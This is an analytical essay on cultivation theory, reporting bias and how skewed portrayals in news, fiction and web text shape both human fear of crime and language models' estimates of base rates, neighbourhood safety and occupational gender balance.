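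Critics soon proposed other explanations for the link between heavy viewing and fear, and Jamieson and Romer (2014) review the dispute in *Violence in Popular U.S. Prime Time TV Dramas*. In Toronto, Doob and Macdonald found that heavy viewing no longer predicted fear once they accounted for neighbourhood crime. Hughes and Hirsch separately reanalysed the surveys that Gerbner's team had used, and the effects disappeared after they added demographic controls. People with low incomes or little education, for example, may both watch more television and have more reason to distrust others. Fear could also lead to more viewing, since frightened people may stay at home in the evening and watch television.

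Gerbner and colleagues replied with two ideas. The first, mainstreaming, is that heavy viewing draws groups with different outlooks towards a common one. Suppose that fear of crime looks like this in two equally large groups:

| | Light viewers | Heavy viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Well-off people | 30% afraid | 45% afraid |
| Poor people | 60% afraid | 45% afraid |

If each group has as many heavy viewers as light ones, 45% of all light viewers and 45% of all heavy viewers are afraid. A researcher who controls for income and then averages the two groups will also find no overall difference, because the 15-point rise in one group cancels the 15-point fall in the other. Yet within each group, the share who are afraid differs greatly between light and heavy viewers.

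The second idea, resonance, is that television has more effect on people whose lives resemble what they watch, such as residents of a violent neighbourhood.

Mainstreaming and resonance are both plausible, so a null result after controls doesn't refute cultivation. But together they can explain almost any pattern. If heavy viewers in a poor district are less afraid than their neighbours, researchers can call it mainstreaming, and if they are more afraid, resonance. The ideas are only testable if researchers predict which will occur where. Neither idea shows that television causes the differences. The meta-analyses don't show this either, because averaging hundreds of surveys makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove a weakness the surveys share.

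The argument continues. *Cultivation at 50* (Morgan, Perloff and colleagues, 2026) reviews the theory's history. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Cumulative Exposure*, Daniel Romer says in a published response that researchers have yet to fully appreciate mainstreaming.

### Violence in drama and fear of crime, 1972 to 2010

Jamieson and Romer asked whether the whole country became more afraid in years when popular dramas were more violent, instead of comparing heavy viewers with light ones. A population's incomes, education and viewing habits change little from year to year, so they are unlikely to explain such a pattern.

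The sample was 475 hours of popular American evening dramas, from *Kojak* and *Hawaii Five-O* to *CSI* and *House M.D.* Twenty trained students counted violent sequences. A sequence is an uninterrupted run of violence by a character or group using one weapon or method, however many people it hurts. A gunman who shoots five people without a pause adds one to the count, and a second if he then switches to a knife. Accidents, natural disasters and ordinary tackles in sport don't count. The count doesn't separate self-defence from attack. The coders agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87.

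Jamieson and Romer used Gallup polls to measure public opinion. Gallup asks respondents whether there is anywhere within a mile of home where they would be afraid to walk alone at night, and whether there is more crime in their area than a year ago.

| | 1972 | Later low | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent sequences per hour | 6.5 | 1.4 (1996) | 3.7 |
| Afraid to walk alone at night | 42% | 30% (2001) | 37% |
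| Say local crime has risen | 51% | 26% (2001) | 49% |

Real violent crime peaked in 1991 at 758 offences per 100,000 people and had fallen to 405 by 2010, while violence in drama was rising again.

Any two series that fall and then rise will correlate, even if they are unrelated. Jamieson and Romer therefore fitted a smooth trend curve to each series and analysed only the departures from it, to see whether fear was above its trend in years when drama was more violent than its own trend.

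With the national crime rate and people's perceptions of local crime held constant, each additional violent sequence per hour of drama went with about one percentage point more people being afraid (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 1.4). Violence in drama did not predict whether people thought local crime had risen, but the national crime rate did (the correlation between their departures from trend was 0.71). The national crime rate was related to fear only through those perceptions.

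The result for fear is less secure than it looks. It rests on 25 yearly data points, and without the controls the correlation is 0.22, which isn't statistically significant. The link appears after adjustment because dramas tended to be more violent in years when crime was below its trend, so the two influences on fear partly cancelled out. Adjusting for this is legitimate, but the published correlations imply an adjusted correlation of only about 0.43, for which an ordinary test would give a p-value of around 0.05. The reported p-value is below 0.001, probably because the method used to estimate the standard errors can make them too small in a sample of this size. The study also has no measure of crime news, which could have affected fear in the same years.

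### Being afraid and believing that crime is common

Someone can leave a shark film afraid to swim and still know that shark attacks are very rare. Jamieson and Romer explain their split result by arguing that drama absorbs viewers in its world and makes them share the characters' emotions, a process psychologists call transportation. The fear can then last even if viewers' beliefs about their own streets don't change.

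If that is right, much of the evidence for mean world syndrome shows little about what viewers believe about base rates. A question about walking alone at night measures fear, and a respondent who scores higher would not necessarily give a higher estimate of the number of assaults. Viewers can become more afraid while their descriptive norms stay the same.

The Gallup question on local crime is an imperfect test of that belief, though, because it asks how crime has changed. A viewer who wrongly thinks that one neighbour in ten is attacked every year can still answer, correctly, that crime hasn't risen since last year. So the study suggests that drama didn't alter people's sense of whether crime was rising or falling, but it can't show whether decades of viewing had already led them to overestimate how much crime there is.

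Jamieson and Romer cite other research that suggests news and drama affect viewers differently. Romer, Jamieson and Aday found that in cities where the news covered crime heavily, watching local television news predicted both fear and perceptions of crime. Holbert, Shah and Kwak found that watching news and police reality programmes predicted fear, but watching crime dramas did not. That fits the idea that viewers discount what they know to be invented, but it conflicts with the finding that violent drama predicts fear. Hermann and colleagues found a stronger effect for total viewing than for viewing of particular genres, which further complicates the comparison.

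### Local crime news

Journalists claim to describe the real world, so viewers have more reason to rely on news than on fiction. *Americans' Experiences With Local Crime News* (Eddy, Lipka and colleagues, 2024) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,146 American adults from January 2024. Among people who often get local crime news, 33% were extremely or very concerned about crime affecting them or their family, compared with 19% of those who sometimes get it and 10% of those who rarely or never do.

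Scoring both sets of answers from 0 to 2 gives a correlation of roughly 0.23, about twice the average cultivation effect. But a correlation doesn't show that the news causes the worry, and Eddy and colleagues point out that people who already worry about crime may follow news about it more closely. Real crime could also produce the pattern, as in Toronto, since people in dangerous areas have more local crime to read about and more reason to worry. The question also again measures how concerned people are rather than how common they think crime is.

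The survey does show that people see a disproportionate amount of news about violent crime. According to Pew Research Center's *The link between local news coverage and Americans’ perceptions of crime* (2024), about 32% of adults see news of local violent crime at least weekly and 37% see news of property crime that often, although the violent crime rate was only about a fifth of the property crime rate in 2022. Eddy and colleagues found that only 9% of people who prefer television for local news think local outlets exaggerate the amount of crime in their area, while 16% think they underplay it.

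Americans are often wrong about the national crime trend. Pew Research Center notes that in 23 of 27 Gallup surveys since 1993, at least 60% said there was more crime nationally than a year earlier, even as the violent crime rate fell by nearly half. This is compatible with the finding that perceptions of local crime follow the crime rate from year to year, because people's answers can rise and fall with real crime and still be too pessimistic almost every time. News coverage is one possible reason for the pessimism, but adults are about as likely to hear about local crime from friends, family and neighbours (71%) as from local news outlets (70%).

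### Learning false facts from stories

Experiments can establish cause much better than surveys. Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003), in *Learning Facts From Fiction*, gave people short stories containing true and false claims about the real world. After a short delay, the readers took a general knowledge test. They drew on the stories for their answers, including false answers that people who had not read the stories rarely gave. Reading the stories more than once increased the effect.

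The readers knew they were drawing on the stories, but reading a claim in a story still made them more likely to believe they had known it before the experiment, even when it was false. Once readers mistake a claim from a story for something they already knew, remembering that the story was fiction no longer gives them a reason to doubt it.

People can pick up errors from stories even when they already know the right answer. Fazio, Barber and colleagues (2013), in *Creating illusions of knowledge*, tested people's general knowledge two weeks before giving them stories with errors such as "Franklin invented the light bulb". Afterwards, some people repeated the errors on questions they had previously answered correctly, even when they had given the highest possible confidence rating. The stories' effect was as large for facts people had known as for facts they hadn't. Repetition also makes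 false statements seem truer to people who know better, according to *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*.

*Learning misinformation from fictional sources* (2015) reported that readers learned more false facts from a plain list of sentences than from a coherent story, although they found the story more engaging. Transportation, or absorption in a story, may help explain why drama frightens people, but this result counts against it as an explanation of how they learn false facts.

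All these experiments concern single facts that a text states outright. A medical drama doesn't state a survival rate, so a viewer who forms an estimate has to infer it from dozens of scenes, possibly while allowing for writers' preference for dramatic cases. The experiments show that people don't keep fiction separate from their knowledge of the world, but not how well they estimate frequencies from stories.

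### What protects people

Knowing that a story is fiction may not protect readers from learning its errors. In *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), Elizabeth Marsh and Lisa Fazio warned students that the stories contained errors, but this didn't reduce the students' reliance on them. Combining the warning with stories written for 12-year-olds, which should have left the students more attention for spotting mistakes, didn't help either. In *Slowing presentation speed increases illusions of knowledge*, giving readers more time increased their reliance on the errors.

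When readers had to press a key each time they noticed an error, they repeated fewer errors on the test. They still repeated about 5% of the errors they had noticed while reading, according to Dreyer (2013), in *Research Bulletin*. People can evidently monitor a story for mistakes, but few do it unprompted, and people watching a crime series have no such prompt.

In *Recent study, but not retrieval, of knowledge protects against learning errors*, studying the correct answers a few minutes before reading a story protected people from learning its errors, but recalling the same answers from memory did not. A fact-check may therefore work best just before the story, and may work only if it supplies the answer.

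Labels can also lose their effect over time, because people tend to forget where they learned something before they forget what they learned. *Believing Things That Are Not True* (Marsh and Yang, 2017) gives the example of a wartime propaganda film that influenced American soldiers' opinions more after nine weeks than after five days. Labels can even fail immediately. In an experiment Marsh and Yang describe, people acting as judges read robbery reports with the false statements printed in red. Those who did a second task while reading recommended longer sentences when the false statements made the crime sound worse. Developers who label false or fictional text for language models face a related problem, though a model doesn't necessarily forget the way people do.

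Direct experience is probably a better safeguard, but the evidence for this is mostly indirect. Between 1972 and 2010, an average of 44% of Americans told Gallup that crime had risen in their own area, whereas since 1993, 60% or more have usually said it had risen nationally. The gap may exist because people see some of what happens in their own area but know the country mainly through the media. It could also come from the different periods, or from a habit of thinking that problems are worse elsewhere.

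A paper from May 2026, listed in Duke University's *Scholarly Works*, reports that people use memories of fiction to imagine events they have not experienced. Most viewers know from their own lives what cooking and commuting are like, but few have seen a police interrogation or a resuscitation, so they may draw on fiction to imagine those.

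## What language models learn from how often things are written about

Television viewers can compare a crime drama with their own experience, such as years of walking home unharmed. A language model that learns only from text has no such experience, so reporting bias could affect it more than it affects people. Computer scientists measured this bias in text before large language models existed and have since looked for it in the models.

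### Murder, breathing and plane crashes in web text

In 2013, Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, looked up everyday and dramatic acts in a Google collection of phrase counts, which covers about a trillion words of web text from around 2006:

| Word or phrase | Count |
|---|---|
| Spoke | 11,577,917 |
| Laughed | 3,904,519 |
| Murdered | 2,843,529 |
| Breathed | 725,034 |
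| Hugged | 610,040 |
| Blinked | 390,692 |
| Was late | 368,922 |
| Was on time | 23,997 |

"Murdered" appears in text nearly four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" 15 times as often as "was on time". People know that breathing is more common than murder, but many programs of the time gathered general knowledge from text by assuming that frequent claims describe what is typical.

Whether murder or breathing ranks higher depends on the method. Adding "inhaled" and "exhaled" would bring breathing to 1.9 million, still behind murder. But KNEXT, a program that extracts general claims from sentences, produced 41,215 claims about breathing and only 16,890 about murder from a different set of texts. This is partly because it discards claims about murder that don't mention a victim. Murder is greatly over-represented by either method, since people breathe about 23,000 times a day and hardly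 anyone commits a murder.

Crashes allow a proper representation ratio, because Gordon and Van Durme also give the number of American crashes in 2006:

| Vehicle | Crashes | Share of crashes | Share of mentions | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 97.7% | 66.7% | 0.68 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 2.3% | 10.3% | 4.5 |
| Plane | 83 | 0.002% | 23.0% | about 12,000 |

The ratio for planes is rough because web pages mention crashes from any country and year, including fictional ones, but no plausible correction would bring it close to 1.

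Grice's rule against saying more than necessary explains part of the pattern. Writers who report that a suicide bomber blew himself up don't add that he died. Gordon and Van Durme point out that interest matters too. Reporters covering a forest fire will mention the destroyed homes, however predictable, but not the dead chipmunks. A scratch on someone's left arm is fairly unusual, but nobody reports it because nobody cares. So rarity alone doesn't determine how much people write about something, and no simple formula converts text counts into real frequencies.

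Gordon and Van Durme also point to sentences that imply facts about ordinary life without stating them. For example, "I hadn't slept in days" suggests that people normally sleep every day, and a language model might learn this from such sentences.

### How early models scored rare acts

In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) repeated the comparison with three early language models. BERT and RoBERTa fill in a missing word, and GPT-2 predicts the next one. They gave the models unfinished sentences such as "The person is ..." and recorded the score each model gave each verb. They also used American statistics to estimate how many times an average person does or undergoes about 20 things in a lifetime, from breathing (660 million times) to being murdered (0.004 times, or about one death in 229).

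Shwartz and Choi then converted the scores and the estimates into shares. Being murdered made up 3.0% of the mentions in web text, but 5.2% of BERT's total and 7.9% of RoBERTa's. Its real share is about two in a trillion. They conclude that the models amplify the bias in their corpora by overestimating very rare acts.

That conclusion fits BERT and RoBERTa better than GPT-2, which gave murder a share of 0.13%, well below its share in web text. Overall, all three models were further from reality than the web counts were, with divergence scores of 3.08 to 3.77, compared with 2.94 for the web counts. But these scores mostly reflect errors about thinking, breathing and blinking, because the measure gives almost all its weight to the most common acts.

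The unfinished sentences are also a problem. People rarely write "the person is breathing" unless it was in doubt, so a model that predicts text perfectly should give "breathing" a low score. Shwartz and Choi acknowledge that the scores aren't frequencies, although researchers often use them to judge plausibility. The experiment shows that these models readily complete sentences with dramatic acts, which doesn't mean that they represent murder as common.

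The models also produced dramatic events in longer continuations. When the prompt said that a man turned on the faucet, followed by "As a result", the smallest GPT-2 model continued with "the fire broke out". The largest described water running in some attempts and blood spraying in another.

### Bananas and the effect of size

Colours make a cleaner test than acts because people can supply the right answers. For *The World of an Octopus* (2021), Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues asked online workers how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of 11 colours. In Google's digitised books, "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana".

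Paik and colleagues then had GPT-2, RoBERTa and another early model, ALBERT, complete sentences such as "Most bananas are ...". For objects with a single typical colour, the models' answers had an average correlation of 0.63 with the counts from books and only 0.40 with people's judgements. Paik and colleagues concluded that training on text alone limits what a model can learn. Models that had also trained on images did better.

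A year later, results from much larger models weakened that conclusion. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) used the same objects to test OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. Picking the colour that appears most often next to the object's name in books gives the right answer for 44% of single-colour objects, and RoBERTa got 43% right. With five worked examples in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 model got 82% right and the largest PaLM model 81%. The smallest GPT-3 model got 20%.

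As PaLM grew from 8 billion to 540 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), its correlation with human judgements rose from 0.53 to 0.66, while its correlation with the book counts fell from 0.62 to 0.60. The larger models therefore did more than copy which words appear side by side.

It isn't clear what that was. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned how writers use words like "most", or may simply have remembered longer passages that state an object's usual colour. A children's book that says bananas are yellow would be enough. The study's two measures, accuracy and rank correlation, depend only on how a model ranks the colours, so a model that gave yellow a 51% chance could score the same as one that gave it 99%. Knowing the typical case is much easier than knowing how often exceptions occur, which is what most questions about human conduct require.

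### Impossible and unlikely events

Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, tested something more closely related to human conduct, which is whether models can distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. They compared the probabilities that five models assign to pairs of sentences with the same words in a different order. In some pairs, one sentence describes an impossible or nearly impossible event, as in "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". In others, the event is only odd, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny".

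The models preferred the sensible version in 93–98% of the first kind of pair and 74–84% of the second. People rated it higher in 100% and 95%, respectively. Accuracy fell much more for the models than for people on the second kind. Larger models did better, but even the largest, with 30 billion parameters, scored below people.

Reporting bias could produce this gap. People almost never write about impossible events such as a laptop buying a teacher, but a boy tutoring his nanny makes a good story, even though it rarely happens. Kauf and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They also compared only pairs of events, so a model could rank every pair correctly and still greatly overestimate how often children tutor their nannies.

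### Estimating shares of the population

*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, November 2025) introduces a benchmark that compares models' answers with actual population shares. Its 169 tasks draw on ten large American datasets, which cover employment and income, health, medical spending, drug use, household finances, political views, college degrees, occupations and FBI arrest records. Seventy-five tasks break an outcome down by one characteristic, such as diabetes by age, and the other 94 combine two to five, such as diabetes by age, sex and income.

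One task concerns marijuana use by age, which a federal survey of drug use records. The benchmark has two ways of getting an estimate from a model. In the first, question prompting, the model receives the question "Has a person aged 16 years ever used marijuana?" with "yes" and "no" as lettered options. Suppose that it gives a probability of 0.01 to the letter for "yes" and 0.03 to the letter for "no", with the rest going to other words. Rescaling the two so that they add up to 1 gives

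$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.03} = 25\%$$

and the benchmark treats this as the model's estimate of the share of 16-year-olds who have used marijuana. It repeats the question with the options in the other order and averages the results, because models can favour a particular letter.

The second way, likelihood prompting, is to ask the model for the probability directly. The model chooses 0%, 100% or one of the 20 five-point ranges between them. If it chooses 0–5%, the benchmark records 2.5%.

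To score an answer, Plečko and colleagues add up the differences between the estimated and real shares of each possible answer, weighting each age group by its size. They compare this distance, D, with the distance of an uninformed guess:

$$S = 100 \times \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{D_{\text{model}}}{D_{\text{guess}}}\right)$$

A score of 0 means no better than the guess, and 100 means that the model's answer is statistically indistinguishable from the survey.

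To continue the example with an invented figure, suppose 15% of 16-year-olds have used marijuana. The model's estimate of 25% is wrong by 0.10 for "yes" and 0.10 for "no", so its distance is 0.20. An uninformed guess of 50% has a distance of 0.70, so the model scores 71. In the tasks with several characteristics, the benchmark also considers a second guess of 0% for any outcome that most people don't have and 100% for any that most do. Here that guess is 0%, which has a distance of 0.30, so the same estimate scores 33 against it.

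The best models' average scores were low with either kind of prompt:

| Prompt | One characteristic | Two to five characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 22 | 17 |
| Likelihood | 41 | 33 |

Most of the models were freely downloadable, such as versions of Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Mistral. Plečko and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini on 63 of the harder tasks, using likelihood prompts. Both beat the downloadable models, but they still did poorly compared with someone who knew only the national average for each outcome and gave it for every group, which would have scored 46. If the benchmark had used that score as its zero point, every model would have scored close to 0.

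This is the most damaging result, although the alternative scores better than one might expect. If 8% of women and 12% of men have some condition, answering 10% for both has an average distance of 0.04, compared with 0.20 for answering 0%, and scores 80. In tasks like this, most of the score comes from getting one number right. Evidently, the models often hadn't learned that number accurately enough, or didn't produce it when asked.

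Some scores of zero are weak evidence of what a model knows. Of 11 tasks on which GPT-4.1 scored zero, eight were about marijuana. Close to half of Americans have tried it, so an uninformed guess of 50% is near the truth for many groups, and an estimate of 40% can easily be less accurate.

### Arrests, jobs and accurate stories

Models did best on the FBI arrest records, the census, college degrees and occupations. The exact tables for three of these four are on government websites, so the models may have learned from them. Plečko and colleagues found no signs of memorisation, but their test relies on the models' confidence, which is indirect evidence.

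Models did well on the arrest tasks, but those tasks cover only the sex and race of people arrested for each type of crime. A model could answer them perfectly and still estimate that there are as many murders as thefts. None of the 169 tasks compares a dramatic event with a mundane one, as the count of murder and breathing does. The benchmark tests knowledge of base rates in general and doesn't directly measure whether models exaggerate what news and fiction exaggerate.

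Plečko and colleagues also tried training models on stories with the right proportions. They drew people at random from the drug survey and had another model write a short story about each. One describes Ethan, a 22-year-old who works part-time in a bookshop, sketches in his notebook, and has never tried marijuana, cocaine or heroin. Ordinary writers would seldom mention drugs a character hasn't taken, but the model had to, so the collection of 2,500 stories has little of the usual reporting bias for drug use. The researchers made a second collection for health in the same way.

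Further training on the stories helped only a little. With likelihood prompts, Llama 3 8B improved on 6 of 10 simple drug tasks and Mistral 7B on 3. Both models scored zero on the 33 drug tasks that combine characteristics, before and after the training. The results for health were inconsistent, and some scores fell.

So training a model on representative stories doesn't automatically teach it the statistics they contain. But both models are small, and 2,500 stories are a tiny amount compared with their earlier training data, so the experiment is weak evidence about what would happen if developers changed the mix of stories throughout pretraining.

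### Whether a yes or no answer reveals an estimate

Question prompting assumes that a model's uncertainty about its answer matches the variation in the population, but there is no good reason why it should. Someone who knows that 15% of 16-year-olds have used marijuana, and has to answer yes or no about one of them, should answer no every time. If a model does the same, the benchmark records an estimate of 0%. That estimate scores zero when compared with the second kind of uninformed guess, so a model with perfect knowledge can get the same score as a model with none.

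The benchmark's results suggest that this matters. Asking for a probability roughly doubles the best scores, so at least some models can output shares that their yes and no answers don't reflect. The question format doesn't explain the whole failure, because the higher scores, 41 and 33, are still low. Post-training, which rewards giving the best answer, doesn't seem to be the main cause either, because base models did no better on average than their post-trained versions.

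The right method depends on the use. A doctor who asks a model for the risk of diabetes needs a correct number, regardless of how the model would answer if asked whether a particular patient has it. A program that invents a thousand survey respondents, or a town full of characters, uses the yes and no answers as its output. A model could state the correct share of smokers when asked and still make every character in the town a smoker.

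The newest models in the published results, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, came out in April 2025. Much more capable ones have since replaced them, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best models know in late 2026. The argument about yes and no answers doesn't depend on the model.

### Neighbourhood names and safety

More recent evidence on fear of crime comes from almost the same question that Gallup has long asked Americans. In *Is Your Neighborhood Safe?* (August 2026), Nguyen and Lin asked seven models, ranging from the small Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4, to rate from 1 to 10 how safe it is to walk alone at night in each of 186 neighbourhoods in Chicago and Los Angeles. The models received the neighbourhood's name, its coordinates, or both.

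When given only coordinates, six of the seven models gave nearly the same rating everywhere, with GPT-4o the clear exception. When given names, the models' ratings varied much more and followed recorded violent crime to some extent, so the names evidently carried information about crime. The rank correlations ran from −0.38 for the weakest model to −0.80 for GPT-4o in Chicago, and from −0.12 to −0.73 in Los Angeles. A correlation of −1 would mean that neighbourhoods with more crime always got lower ratings.

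They also carried information about who lives there. In Chicago, all seven models lowered their ratings more in neighbourhoods with a larger share of Black residents. But that share correlates strongly with the violent crime rate across the city (r = 0.75), so a model that responded only to crime would produce much the same pattern. After Nguyen and Lin controlled for crime and income, only GPT-4o clearly penalised neighbourhoods with more Black residents.

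The two are much easier to separate in Los Angeles, where the comparison uses the share of Hispanic residents. Nguyen and Lin estimate that, when crime rate and household income are the same, GPT-4o-mini rates a neighbourhood that is 78% Hispanic 1.14 points less safe than one that is 11% Hispanic. For DeepSeek V4, the difference is 1.35 points. All seven models showed this kind of penalty. A simpler comparison of 28 pairs of neighbourhoods with similar crime rates also showed it, although the neighbourhoods in each pair could still differ in income.

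Recorded crime reflects policing as well as offending, which could bias the comparison. Nguyen and Lin checked this with homicides, which the police nearly always record, and with offences such as trespass, whose recording depends more on where officers patrol. The models' caution followed homicide rather than the other offences, so the models were probably not just reproducing patrol patterns. However, crime per resident is an imperfect measure of danger to someone walking at night. If a neighbourhood's population partly predicts danger that the crime figures miss, some of the apparent penalty would be accurate.

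Two further experiments with GPT-4o-mini make that less likely to be the full explanation. Placing a neighbourhood's name in the other city, as in "the Englewood neighborhood of Los Angeles", barely changed the ratings. Even when the prompt gave a Los Angeles neighbourhood's crime-rate ranking within the city, the model rated more heavily Hispanic neighbourhoods as less safe than their crime rates warranted.

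How often people write about a neighbourhood doesn't explain the penalty either. Nguyen and Lin controlled for views of the neighbourhood's Wikipedia page and for how often its name appears in a large public training corpus, and the penalty stayed about the same. What people write about a place therefore seems to matter more than how much they write. Correcting only the number of mentions would leave this error in place.

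The models may be reproducing people's beliefs. Earlier studies that Nguyen and Lin cite found that residents of several American cities perceive more crime where more young Black men live, even after accounting for measured crime. A model that learned this association from text would reflect residents' fears accurately but misjudge their actual risk. A rating from 1 to 10 can't distinguish the two, because it isn't an estimate of the number of crimes.

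In Los Angeles, the models that were best at placing neighbourhoods in the right part of the city also lowered their ratings most in Hispanic areas, so greater knowledge didn't remove the problem. With only seven models, this could reflect some other difference between them, and the relationship was weak in Chicago. Still, it is a reason not to generalise from the banana example, where larger models became more accurate.

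### Forecasting contests

Forecasting gives a more favourable picture of how well AI systems can use base rates. Metaculus, a website that collects predictions, regularly compares AI systems, called bots, with professional forecasters. Ben Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a statistical tie on questions from May to August 2026, with a team of ten professionals leading a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026, but a year earlier it had been 20 points. In September, bots took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

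A forecaster who doesn't know how often similar events happen will usually do badly. Suppose that some kind of dramatic event happens in 2% of cases, and a bot gives it a 20% chance every time. Metaculus's usual scores are logarithmic, so the average cost compared with a forecaster who says 2% would be

$$100 \left( 0.02 \ln \frac{0.02}{0.20} + 0.98 \ln \frac{0.98}{0.80} \right) \approx 15 \text{ points per question}$$

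If the best systems of 2026 treated the news as a fair sample of events when they forecast, they would predict far too many wars, resignations and disasters. The gap of 0.26 points is too small for that, unless the professionals make the same mistakes.

This is good evidence about forecasting systems but much weaker evidence about what a model has learned from its corpus. Bots in the contest can search for past cases and current figures before they answer, and the contest scores a team of the best ones. The models in the benchmark were older and almost always answered from memory. Either difference could explain why one set of results looks so much better than the other.

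The questions also differ, because forecasting contests need events whose outcomes somebody will announce by a fixed date, such as an election or a company's earnings. These are the best-recorded parts of life. No contest includes questions about how many lost wallets people will return next month or how often detectives will lie to suspects, because nobody will publish the answers. A bot can be excellent at contest questions and still have little besides stories to draw on for questions about conduct like this.

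### The kinds of text behind the errors

None of these studies isolates fiction or news as the cause of a model's errors. Gordon and Van Durme suggest that reporting bias varies by genre, with sports pages, for example, over-reporting matches compared with crimes, but their web counts mix all genres. Shwartz and Choi suspect that BERT predicts death so often because Wikipedia has many entries on dead people, and that RoBERTa predicts murders and arrests because its training data included a wider range of web text. That is plausible, but the two models were also trained differently, and both learned from novels too.

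The colour study roughly compares two types of text, and the more factual one does worse. For objects with a single typical colour, the colour mentioned most often in Google's book collection is right 44% of the time, compared with 25% for Wikipedia, even though the books include fiction. The book collection is also vastly larger, so the difference may have nothing to do with genre. An encyclopedia also has even less reason than a novel to mention an object's typical colour, such as the yellow of a banana.

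In the neighbourhood study, a place's bad reputation could come from crime reports, detective novels, online forums or property listings. Nguyen and Lin attribute the penalty to the training text because all seven models show it. But models from different companies learn from many of the same sources, so their agreement doesn't show which source is responsible.

A direct test would be to pretrain several copies of the same model on equal amounts of text, leaving out news from one and fiction from another, and then ask each to estimate the same base rates. Researchers would still have to choose what to replace the missing text with. If they replaced novels with government statistics, any improvement might come from adding the statistics rather than from removing the novels.

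## Occupations on screen and in stories written by models

Jobs are unusually well suited to tracing a distortion from text into a model. Governments count who does which work, which gives researchers a base rate. The Allen Institute for AI, in the United States, publishes its OLMo language models and their training text. Researchers can therefore compare the actual workforce with the jobs portrayed in the training text and in the model's own stories.

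### Jobs on screen

Characters in top-rated scripted television series tend to work in law, medicine or the police, according to a Rutgers University report on students who watched about 200 episodes. Police officers, lawyers and doctors make up only about 2% of American workers. If they made up even a third of working characters, their share on screen would be about 17 times their share of the workforce.

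A Florida State University study, described in the Los Angeles Times' *Coming This Fall* in 1992, found that 58% of characters had either no job on screen or an unrealistic one, such as vampire hunter. The figure is less surprising given that more than half of all Americans at the time, including children and pensioners, had no paid job.

The largest count of occupations is in *Representation of professions in entertainment media* (Baruah, Somandepalli and Narayanan, 2022) and covers dialogue. The researchers searched the subtitles of about 136,000 titles, mostly films and television episodes, from 1950 to 2017. They found 3.66 million mentions of jobs, about one for every 260 words. Their program had to separate jobs from other meanings of the same words, such as "cobbler" for a dessert. In a check of 200 job words, 94% of the uses it counted as jobs were correct, but it missed 22% of the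 genuine mentions.

Only three of 23 official groups of occupations became more common in dialogue: computing and mathematics; science; and arts, sport and media. Sixteen became less common, including farming, construction and the armed forces. Baruah and colleagues also compared mentions with American employment from 1999 to 2017 and found that they rose and fell together for 14 of 22 groups. They moved clearly in opposite directions for health professionals and for social and religious workers.

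This is weak evidence that scripts follow the labour market. Twenty-two coin tosses would give at least 14 heads about one time in seven. The study also compares only trends, so it gives no representation ratios. Scripts could mention a job 50 times too often and still match its employment trend perfectly.

It records how characters talk about each job. More than half of the mentions of police that expressed an opinion were negative, while those of engineers and astronauts tended to be positive. Baruah and colleagues describe the tone towards manual work as largely negative, but positive mentions outnumbered negative ones in all 23 groups of occupations, so the tone was still positive overall, just less so than for other work.

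Male job titles mostly outnumber female ones in the subtitles, and "policeman" appears far more often than "policewoman". A model that learned from film dialogue who does which job should therefore write mainly about men.

### Women in most jobs

Recent models do the opposite. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) asked ten models for the opening of a story whose main character has a given job, 75 times for each of 106 jobs. The prompt asked for the character's full name, and a program inferred the character's sex from it. The program agreed with human labels in 98.8% of 3,000 stories.

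Women were the main characters in at least 80% of the stories for 35 jobs, and men for only five. Averaged over the jobs, men's share of the main characters was 14 to 29 percentage points below their share of the American workforce, depending on the model. Most main characters were women even in some jobs that people regard as neutral or slightly male, such as lawyer.

The order of the jobs was much more conventional. Chen and colleagues ranked them from most male to most female in the stories, then compared this ranking with labour statistics and with people's ratings of how male each job seems. The ranking was closer to the ratings for all ten models, but the difference was modest. Their average results imply that the models put roughly 82% of pairs of jobs in the same order as the ratings, and 78% in the same order as the statistics. Some of the gap may come from the statistics, which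 often combine several jobs, such as writer and author, in one category.

Chen and colleagues suspect that post-training causes the surplus of women. Their evidence is that GPT-2 XL, an older model without such training, wrote 82% of its stories about men. But GPT-2 XL also learned from different text and is far less capable than the newer models, so following one model through its training is a better test.

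### From corpus to base model

In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) studied an early model, OLMo 7B. They took up to 100,000 documents for each of 220 jobs from its training corpus, Dolma, and counted male and female words in sentences that mention the job. Only 28 jobs had more female words than male ones. Homemaker had the highest share of female words, at 85%.

The researchers then gave the base model neutral openings, such as one about a worker's typical day, and counted the gendered words in the text it wrote. The gender balance across jobs closely followed the corpus, but with even fewer women. On average, a job's gender split was 25 percentage points away from even in the corpus and 35 in the base model's text.

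Thaler and colleagues conclude that the model amplifies the bias, but their two measurements differ in a way that could produce the same result even if the model did not amplify it. They counted words in the corpus, but in the model's output they counted whole texts and discarded any with words for both sexes. Suppose that 75% of the gendered words for some job are male and that each text contains two such words, drawn independently. Then 90% of the texts that mention only one sex will be about men. In real texts the words often refer to the same person, so the effect is smaller but in the same direction.

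After post-training the pattern reversed, and for most jobs the final model wrote about women more often than their share of the workers would predict. Yet male words outnumbered female ones by 61% to 39% in the examples the developers used in the first stage of post-training.

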